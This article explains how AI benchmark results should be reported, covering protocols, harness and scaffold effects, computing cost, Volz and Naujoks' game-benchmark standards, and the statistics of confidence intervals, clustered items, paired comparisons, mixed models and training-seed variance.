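# Reporting AI Benchmark Results: The Problems, the Computing Cost and the Statistics

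## What a benchmark report has to tell its reader

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run their systems on benchmarks to track progress and compare systems. Each problem is called an item, and it might be an exam question, a software bug to fix or a video game level. The public usually sees the result as a single number in a table or an announcement.

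Suppose a company announces that system A scores 87 on some benchmark and system B scores 83. Readers cannot tell from this whether the scores are percentages of items solved, points in a game, or ratings. If they are percentages, A's lead is four items on a 100-item benchmark and forty on a 1,000-item one. Readers also need the protocol, which consists of the items, prompts, permitted tools, limits and scoring method that the testers fixed for the test. If A could run computer code and B could not, the four-point difference may be due to that tool.

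Two layers of software can affect a model's score. The harness gives the model the test items, then collects and scores its answers. The scaffold is the code around a model that lets it act as an agent, with tools, memory and retries. Many people in the field use "harness" for both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness", and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. The harness alone can give the same model a very different score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites testers who used different harnesses and reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an older language model, on the same exam benchmark, MMLU.

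A run is one complete pass of a system through a benchmark. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run tends to give a slightly different score. The seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat the run. A's 87 might be the score from its only run, the average of ten runs, or the best of ten. The computing budget is the amount of time, operations, tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), attempts or money a solution may use. A four-point lead should be read differently if A spent a hundred dollars per item and the other system spent one. It also matters who ran the test. Batzner and colleagues label results as first-party when the system's developer ran the test and third-party when someone independent did, because the two have different incentives.

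### A proposal from game research

Researchers who study game-playing programs developed a systematic way to answer these questions before language models dominated the field. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) proposed that every report describe the problem, the complexity of the solution, and how the researchers measured performance.

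Their complaint was about famous victories. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so this is roughly 7 × 10²² operations.

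Volz and Naujoks admired these results but thought that a game studio could learn little from them. The winning systems combined many components and needed large datasets and expensive machines. Usually nobody had solved the same problem another way, so nobody could tell which component was responsible for the success or whether a method that needed fewer resources would have worked. They also pointed to Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. It had done well in research competitions for a decade but had not had a similar effect on commercial games. They suggested, as one possible reason, that a studio on a tight budget could not afford to find out whether the method suited its game.

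They therefore separated three kinds of test. A milestone challenge is one narrowly defined problem at the limit of what programs can do, such as beating a champion at Dota 2. A competition may contain many problems, but it must produce a winner, so its organisers have to choose a criterion for winning. That criterion favours some approaches and encourages entrants to tune their programs to it. They use "benchmark" to mean a varied set of test cases that ideally covers every type of challenge in the intended application and needs no final ranking. This definition is stricter than the everyday one, and under it many of today's leaderboards are closer to competitions.

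They derived ten requirements from this aim. Results should be measurable, meaningful, interpretable, generalisable, reproducible and robust against trivial changes, such as a new colour for an object in the game. The benchmark should be affordable to run, its makers should disclose its biases, and reports should account for the complexity of each solution. The remaining requirement, and the most demanding in practice, is that two researchers should be able to compare their systems from separately obtained results, without further experiments. This is possible only if each report contains everything the other researcher needs for the comparison.

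An earlier version of the three-part structure came from a working group that Volz led at a seminar in Germany in December 2019. The seminar's report, Liu, Schaul and colleagues' *Artificial and Computational Intelligence in Games*, lists four headings: objective, constraints, problem definition and scientific method. The group put computing cost and built-in human knowledge under constraints. The 2020 paper gives them their own part, which is useful because what a system uses can differ widely from what the rules allow it to use.

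### The problem

A description of the problem, for Volz and Naujoks, covers the task, the performance measure, the interface and the constraints.

The task includes the obstacles that make it hard. In chess, a player sees the whole board and chooses from a finite list of legal moves. Minimax search, which looks ahead through every move and every reply, suits such a game in principle, but chess has too many options per turn for a program to search the full tree. A version with far fewer options would be the same type of task but much easier for a program. If some of the pieces were hidden, as in strategy games with a "fog of war", the program would have to weigh several possible positions before each move.

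Connect-X, a challenge on the competition site Kaggle, generalises Connect 4 by varying how many pieces a player must line up. On a small board with a short line, a program can search every continuation and play perfectly, but on larger boards the same program runs out of computing power. A perfect record on the small board is therefore poor evidence of how well the program will play on a large one, so a report should give the dimensions. For a language-model agent, the equivalent facts are the length of the job, the size of the codebase or document collection, and how much the instructions leave out. Anthropic gives the example of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a competent agent can fail if a task asks for a script without naming a file path but the scoring tests check only one path.

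Volz and Naujoks ask of the performance measure when the player gets feedback, whether the score shows degrees of success or only a win or loss, and whether it depends on other players. The equivalent in an agent test is the grader, the logic that scores an attempt. A grader may read what the agent wrote or inspect what it did. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight but the airline's database contains no reservation, the two kinds of grader would disagree.

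The interface is the information a program receives and the actions it can take. It limits which methods can work. For example, the route-finding algorithm Jump Point Search runs only on grids, while A* runs on any network of points. Reports should also list extras such as a simulator for trying out moves, recordings of human play, or advance access to the test setup. Constraints are the rules on eligible solutions, such as the limit of 40 milliseconds per move in the General Video Game AI competition.

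The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) illustrates all four elements. It describes a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions.

- *Task:* work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game, then win it.
- *Interface:* a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and at most seven actions (five keys, an undo, and the selection of a cell).
- *Constraint:* on each level, testers stop the agent after five times the median human number of actions.
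- *Performance measure:* if the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap for very fast solutions. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%.

For language models, the interface also includes memory, and a report that omits the memory settings can make a comparison misleading. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize published two scores for one model at the same reasoning setting. The model scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, where it kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. It scored 98.6% under the Provider Adapter, where it kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and the software condensed long conversations. This report treats such memory as part of the scaffold. OpenAI had already traced an earlier model's low score to the same cause in *How enabling two settings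 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize now reports both figures with labels, since the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface and the Provider Adapter tests a model with the features its maker designed for it. The label also matters for the highest scores, since the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the adapter, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

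### The complexity of the solution

*ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game. An agent can reason for an hour between two moves, or call its own tools, without lowering its score. A report therefore needs to give the resources used alongside the score, and ARC Prize plots cost against performance on its leaderboard. Volz and Naujoks ask for more than cost, and distinguish five kinds of complexity. A competition entry from December 2026 illustrates each kind. Frieder (2026) describes it in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of static grid puzzles, and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, both on the contest's public leaderboards.

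| Kind of complexity | For a game-playing program | For a language-model agent | In the 2026 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Processors, memory, operating system, compilers, libraries | Exact model version, hosting service or local engine, scaffold version | Four L4 graphics processors (ARC-AGI-2); one RTX PRO 6000 (ARC-AGI-3); the Codex agent software |
| Computational | Processor load, memory and running time, in training and in play | Tokens, attempts, hours and dollars, in training and in use | Twelve hours (ARC-AGI-2); nine hours (ARC-AGI-3) |
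| Model | Architecture and number of hyperparameters (settings outside the learned weights) | Parameter count, compression, extra training | A 176-billion-parameter model, pruned and partly compressed to three bits per weight |
| Implementation | Difficulty of building and modifying the program | Number of cooperating agents and custom parts | Independent solvers and a refiner that revises their answers (ARC-AGI-2); modified model-serving software |
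| Built-in human knowledge | Expert heuristics, hand-chosen constants, coded strategies | Task-specific prompts, hand-picked tools, practice on look-alike items | A routine for testing guesses about the rules and filing the results; no training on the test games |

Some of these entries are harder to fill in for a commercial model. A tester who uses the model over the internet cannot count its parameters or see its hardware. The tester can still record the version and the provider, and Batzner and colleagues want both reported because the same model can give different outputs when different services run it. Scherer (2026) points out in *How to benchmark*, a guide for programming-language researchers, that "the most recent" release is obvious on the day of writing but hard to identify two years later.

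The GPT-6 Astra results are a reason to report the amount spent instead of inferring it from the score. Volz and Naujoks mention a general assumption that more computing brings better performance, but under the Standard harness, ARC Prize paid $48,090 for a score of 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and only $26,098 for 62.7% at maximum effort.

Built-in human knowledge is probably the easiest of the five to overlook, because it may be in a prompt or in the choice of tools. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around a few of its public games and tried these on the others. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% with a scaffold from Duke. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The foundation concluded that such scaffolds contain their designers' understanding of particular games, and *ARC-AGI-3* keeps them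 off the official leaderboard. That policy is debatable, since a good scaffold has practical value, and the foundation runs a separate community leaderboard for such entries. Either way, a reader who sees only the 97.1% will credit the model with work done by the scaffold's designers.

### The performance

Volz and Naujoks want every report to assess the statistical significance of its results, because most games and most programs involve chance. They leave the formulas to other literature and spend more time on opponents, variety of test cases and aggregation.

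A program may play a game alone, with or against baseline characters that the environment supplies, or against other programs or humans. An exam benchmark is like playing alone. Tests of customer-service agents are closer to playing with a supplied character. In τ-Bench, for example, a second language model plays the customer. The choice of that second model can make the task easier or harder, so it belongs in the report. The rules for awkward cases belong there too. When human players abandoned a game against OpenAI Five, the developers counted it as a win for their system. That is defensible, but a different rule would have given a different win rate.

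Variety can come from rematches, new competitors, new maps or levels of the same game, or different games. For language models, a rematch is a repeated run, a new map is a new item of the same kind, and a different game is another benchmark. Each kind of variety supports different conclusions. For example, ten runs over the same fifty items show how consistent a system is on those items, but not how it would perform on new ones.

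Developers also have to combine repeated attempts into one figure. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. The chance that it succeeds in all of three attempts is 0.75³, about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds in at least one is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. A developer could therefore honestly report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same agent, depending on how it combines the attempts.

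Volz and Naujoks distinguish most sharply between absolute and relative scores. An absolute score depends only on the system and the test, such as the share of items solved or the win rate against a fixed set of opponents. A relative score also depends on who else took part. Chess ratings are relative, and so are chat-model ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Rank points are also relative, and a new entrant can reverse the order of two existing players. Suppose A finishes ahead of B in three games and behind it in two. With one point for each first place, A leads by 3 to 2. Then C enters, finishing last in the three games that A won and between B and A in the other two. With two points for first place and one for second, C has 2 points and B now leads A by 7 to 6, although neither A nor B played any differently.

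For this reason Volz and Naujoks recommend absolute measures for benchmarks and relative ones only for competitions, where the aim is to rank entrants. An absolute score still needs a baseline for comparison. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing earns about 25%, so a score of 83 is less impressive there than on a test where guessing earns almost nothing. Volz and Naujoks ask for the scores of human players, a random player and some popular standard methods. Scherer also recommends a naive baseline, partly because it can expose faults in the author's own program. The ratio in the ARC-AGI-3 formula uses human action counts as a baseline, but the score is still absolute because those counts stay the same when new entrants are added.

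### What the proposal left unsettled

Volz and Naujoks could not offer an agreed list of task types. They hoped cognitive scientists could help, but noted that those scientists had no consensus either. Tasks are hard to classify because a single obstacle can call on several abilities. A player who faces hidden information can memorise what it saw earlier, plan for several possibilities or react fast, and a win does not reveal which of these it did. ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. Its designers name four abilities (exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning) and combine them into one measure of efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% could have looked like weak planning, but the jump to 98.6% suggests that most of the missing points were related to memory.

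As of 2020, they had also not tried the guidelines on real experiments, so the case for the three-part report rested on argument. They kept the wording abstract so that it would fit many games, called their list of complexities incomplete, and planned to test the scheme later by comparing actual programs. They also warned against accepting a paper solely on its benchmark score, because they expected this to produce a flood of small adjustments aimed at the score. Agreement on what to report has come slowly since. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on its own draft guidance with a deadline of 31 March 2026.

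## Statistical theory: how uncertain a single benchmark score is

Suppose system B answers 83 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly. With 100 other questions of the same kind, B might have scored 79 or 88. A tester can use the 100 results to estimate how much the score would typically vary from one such set of questions to another. Testers often omit this calculation, though it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

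### From item scores to a 95% interval

Suppose that the benchmark's authors pick each of the *n* items independently from a large stock of possible items. Item scores then vary around their mean with some variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of *n* scores has variance *n*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* turns it into an average and divides its variance by *n*², which leaves σ²/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the value it estimates:

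standard error = σ/√*n*

Testers do not know σ, the true standard deviation of the item scores, so they estimate it from the scores they observed. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a benchmark needs four times as many items to halve it.

The formula becomes simpler when every answer is either right (1) or wrong (0). If a system answers a share *p* of the items correctly, each right answer lies 1 − *p* above the mean and each wrong one lies *p* below it. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*), so

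standard error of a proportion = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For B this is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or 3.8 percentage points.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. About 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Testers therefore usually report the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval, which for B runs from 75.6% to 90.4%. The 95% means that if many testers each drew their own 100 items and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true value.

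This calculation has a weak point. It uses the standard error for a true value of exactly 83%, which is the quantity in doubt. A method that Wilson published in 1927 instead looks for every true value *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed score. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation. With *s* for the observed score and *z* = 1.96, its two solutions are

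(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a score of 83 out of 100, the interval is centred on 81.78% with a margin of 7.33 points, so it runs from about 74% to 89%. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, gives the same range for this example. The interval extends further below 83% than above it because standard errors shrink as the true value approaches 100%.

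### Items that belong together

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this theory to language models, and much of the later work builds on that paper. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. The benchmark score is then an estimate of the model's average score over that population, which is what the tester wants to know. In practice, benchmark authors usually choose and filter their questions deliberately rather than drawing them at random. An interval computed this way applies to questions that the same authors might have produced by the same process, which may differ from the questions that users ask.

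The simple formula also assumes that items are independent, which is false for many benchmarks. A reading test may have ten questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may miss several of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for such data. For each passage, the tester adds up the differences between its item scores and the overall average, then squares the total. The tester then adds the squares for all passages, divides by *n*² and takes the square root.

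Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions each, and a system gets every question right on eight passages and every question wrong on the other two. Its score is 80%. Each question in the eight passages scores 0.2 above the average, so the deviations in each passage sum to 2, which gives 4 when squared. Each question in the other two scores 0.8 below the average, so the deviations in each passage sum to −8, which gives 64 when squared. The squares add up to 8 × 4 + 2 × 64 = 160. Dividing by 100² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 12.6 points, whereas the simple formula gives 4.0. The larger figure is the same as for ten independent questions, because the test provides only ten independent observations.

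Real data are less extreme, but the correction can still be large. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that correcting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, but rose only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

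Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how badly the simple formula can fail. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer them and repeatedly drew 100 problems from the results. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it covered the true value only 51% of the time.

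Clustering methods also work poorly here, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Resampling whole templates, which follows the same logic as Miller's correction, raised coverage only to 85%. Qiu got better results by estimating the similarity within templates from separate questions. If ρ is the correlation between items from one source and each source supplies *m* items, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). The estimate from the separate questions was ρ = 0.74, so with ten variants per template, intervals should be 2.77 times as wide. This brought coverage on the tests with fewer templates back to between 93% and 98%.

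Not every grouping matters this much. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, and Qiu found that differences between repositories typically accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Readers cannot guess how much grouping matters for a given benchmark, which is a good reason to report the number of clusters next to the number of questions, as Miller suggests.

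### Differences between items and randomness within them

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Miller splits the score on each item into *x*, the model's average over many attempts at that item, and a random part that depends on the attempt. If *V* is the variance of *x* between items, *W* is the average variance within an item, and the model answers each item *K* times, then

variance of the benchmark score = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

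Repeated sampling reduces only the second term. More items reduce both.

Miller's example assumes that a model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. On 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points with one answer per item and 3.5 points with four. Unlimited repetition would reduce it only to 2.9 points. A tester who treated four answers to each of 100 items as 400 separate items would get 2.5 points, which is less than the error with unlimited repetition. Miller's remedy is to average the answers to each item and compute the standard error from the 100 averages.

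Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it removes randomness with less computing, but can increase the variance between items. For example, suppose a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across items. At temperature zero, the model always picks the answer it favours, so it is always right on an item where its chance was 60% and always wrong where its chance was 40%. The randomness within items disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from randomness within items at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between items at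 0.2, but the total was about the same.

Close agreement between repeated runs can therefore make a score look more certain than it is. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for models that interpret images and video, ran one model three times at temperature zero with different seeds. The scores had a standard deviation below half a point on every task measured. The paper warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same items.

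### Comparing two systems

Suppose system A scored 87 on the same 100 items, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. If the two scores were independent, the variance of their difference would be the sum of their variances, so the difference would have a standard error of √(3.76² + 3.36²), or about 5.0 points. The 95% interval for A's lead would run from −5.9 to 13.9 points. This is the best estimate a reader can make from the two published scores alone.

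A tester with the item-level results can compare systems A and B more precisely by subtracting B's score from A's on each item and analysing the differences. Both systems faced the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard, so part of the luck in the choice of items affects both scores equally and cancels in the subtraction. In Miller's terms, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the two systems' scores.

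Suppose A and B disagreed on eight items, with A right on six of them and B right on two. They were both right on 81 items and both wrong on 11. The differences are +1 six times, −1 twice and 0 on the other 92 items. Their mean is 0.04 and their variance is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784, so the standard error is √(0.0784/100), or 2.8 points. The interval for A's lead now runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points, which is much narrower than before but still includes zero. An exact calculation also gives little evidence that A is better, since a fair coin tossed eight times splits 6 to 2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

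Eight disagreements would be fairly few. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks with one answer per item, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For A and B, that would be about 3.6 points. Wang also found that the remaining noise in a paired comparison comes mostly from randomness in a model's answers to the same item, so averaging several answers per item helps more than it would for a single score. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance at the usual 5% level. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

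Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test of whether two systems differ, though readers who have only the intervals often use it. AAIMES Network applies it to scores of 83 and 87 and says that, given overlapping intervals, there might be no reason to believe that one system is better. That is correct for this example, but two intervals separate only if the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 times the *sum* of the standard errors, a threshold of 14 points here. The unpaired test requires only 9.9 points, because independent errors partly cancel, and the paired test requires 5.5.

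The overlap rule can mislead. For example, on a benchmark ten times as large, if A scores 870 out of 1,000 and B scores 830, their separate intervals run from 84.9% to 89.1% and from 80.7% to 85.3%, so they overlap. But the unpaired interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points, which excludes zero. If only A is right on 60 questions and only B is right on 20, the paired interval runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points.

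An interval that includes zero also does not show that two systems are equal. On the 100-item test, the results are as consistent with a nine-point lead for A as with a small lead for B. To support a claim of equality, a tester would have to decide beforehand the largest gap that counts as negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero.

### How many items a comparison needs

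The same formulas can tell a tester before the test whether it is worth running. To count as significant at the 5% level, an observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the observed gap below the threshold half of the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. If *D* is the variance of the item-by-item differences and δ is the gap to detect, then δ = 2.80√(*D*/*n*), and therefore

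*n* = 2.80² × *D*/δ²

Miller's example has two models whose chances of success are each spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, with a correlation of 0.5 between them and no randomness within items. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so *D* is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and detecting a three-point gap takes about 730 items. Miller's paper gives *D* as 1/9 because of an arithmetic error, which leads to a figure of 969 items and is the basis for its advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. With one random right-or-wrong answer per item, *D* rises to 5/12 and the number of items needed rises to about 3,600. For A and B, with *D* = 0.0784, detecting a four-point gap would take about 385 items.

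If the number of items is fixed, collecting more answers per item can partly make up for having too few items. In another of Miller's examples, a benchmark has 198 items. With the slip corrected, raising the answers per item from one to ten reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7. Many current benchmarks have fewer than 198 items. Wang notes that Terminal-Bench, the collection of command-line tasks, has fewer than 100.

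### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether the differences between items belong in the interval depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, makes this choice explicit by distinguishing two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected performance on exactly the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar items.

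The same average is often the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so the uncertainty comes only from randomness within items. Generalized accuracy also carries uncertainty from the choice of items. Under Miller's assumption that the items' success chances are evenly spread, the standard errors on a 100-item benchmark would be as follows.

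| Answers per item | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 points |

Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and *New Report*, NIST's summary of the study, notes that some pairs of models did. The distinction also clarifies Wang's objection that Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals are incorrect because they reflect only the variation between runs. Such intervals suit benchmark accuracy, and Wang's own reasoning allows for them when only a specific set of questions matters. They are too narrow for claims about command-line work in general, and readers can tell which claim an interval supports only if the report says so.

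Keller and colleagues also recommend a different way to estimate generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model. Statisticians in other fields have long used such models, but AI testers rarely do. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers gives system *j* a probability *p* of solving item *i*, where

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ²

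The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. The system's ability, *b*ⱼ, is a fixed quantity to estimate. The item's easiness, *u*ᵢ, is treated as random because the item is drawn at random. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a similar mixed model to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, with a random effect for each paper.

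Suppose *b* is 1.59 and τ is 1. The system solves an item of average difficulty 83% of the time, an item one unit harder 64% of the time, and an item one unit easier 93% of the time. Its generalized accuracy, the average over the whole range of difficulties, is about 79%. This is below 83% because harder items lower the system's accuracy more than easier items raise it.

Keller and colleagues applied their method to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging repeated answers gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula's intervals were much too wide because it includes variation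 between items, which does not matter when the test is fixed.

Fitting the statistical model also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty for the models. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to separate the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question but varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore help most on the penguin task, while collecting repeated answers would help more on the fallacy task.

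The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple formula needs enough independent items. The mixed model above also assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve, and that an item that is hard for one system is equally hard for the rest on the log-odds scale. These assumptions can narrow the interval without more data, but if they are wrong, the interval may be narrow and misplaced. NIST therefore limits its claim to "well specified" models and notes that testers can check some of the assumptions against the data.

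The GSM-Symbolic benchmark paper reported that 25 language models did consistently worse on new variants of school mathematics problems than on the originals. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of them, using mixed models with a random effect for each question template. The change was statistically significant for only eight language models, though this does not show that the other twelve were unaffected. Some of the mixed models failed to fit properly at first. When the researchers then refitted each one on 2,000 resampled sets of templates, two language models lost the significance they had shown under the first method. A report that uses a mixed model should therefore give its equation and the fitting method. It is also sensible to give the simple interval next to the mixed model's, so that readers can see how much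 precision comes from the assumptions.

### When the benchmark is small

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that the average score is approximately normally distributed only when there are many items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many current benchmarks are too small for this. Expert-written items are expensive; one set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Large benchmarks also often consist of small subtasks that need separate analysis.

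The normal approximation clearly fails when a system solves every item. For a system that solves all 20 items of a test, the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's method gives about 84% to 100%. The approximation can also fail in paired comparisons. Suppose that A and B had disagreed on only four items and A had been right on all of them. The normal interval for A's four-point lead would run from 0.2 to 7.8 points and exclude zero. But four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, so A's result would be only weak evidence of a difference.

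Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. The nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, also contained it too rarely.

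For a single score on independent items, they recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test. If all accuracies from 0 to 100% start out equally plausible, then after *c* correct answers out of *n* the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *c* and 1 + *n* − *c*. For B the parameters are 84 and 18, and the middle 95% of the distribution again runs from about 74% to 89%. In the simulations of small tests with clustered or paired items, only Bayesian models that accounted for the clustering or pairing gave reliable coverage, and Miller's clustered formula did not.

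The usual objection to Bayesian methods is the choice of prior. The simulations also favoured these methods somewhat, because the simulated accuracies came from the same distribution the analysis assumed. Bowyer and colleagues therefore tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. They accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of items but decline to name a fixed number below which it fails.

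*HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes a similar position. It offers software for fitting Bayesian mixed models to tests with fewer than 20 results. The method estimates related groups of items together, so the estimate for a group with few results also draws on results from the other groups. The paper describes the method's quality checks as demanding, since the user has to confirm that the fitting procedure worked.

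For a single score on 100 independent items, the dispute is over a small shortfall in coverage, 92.5% instead of 95%. Wilson's method fixes this, and there is little reason not to use it. Ignoring clusters is a far bigger mistake, and in Qiu's results it lowered coverage to 51%. The case for Bayesian models is strongest when a test is both small and clustered, because the simple corrections fail there.

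### Variation between training runs

All of these intervals describe one trained model. Developers often want to make the broader claim that their training *method* is better. A method can produce a different model each time, because the seed for a training run fixes choices such as the network's starting values and the order of the data.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, ran into this problem years ago. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' averages differed significantly (*p* = 0.0016), although only the seeds were different. Researchers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs or reported only their best ones. According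 to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five seeds.

The problem also affects language models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, further trained existing models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting differences between versions of their training data before they repeated one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points exceeded the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per version. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the pattern looks more like one occasional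 failure than steady noise, but variation this large still undermines conclusions from single runs.

Training seeds do not always matter this much. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found statistically significant differences more often than chance would produce on one benchmark, and less often on another. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore variation between seeds because the models' weights are already fixed. A report that credits a training method with a higher score should state how many times the developers trained each version and give the spread of the scores.

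### What an interval cannot cover

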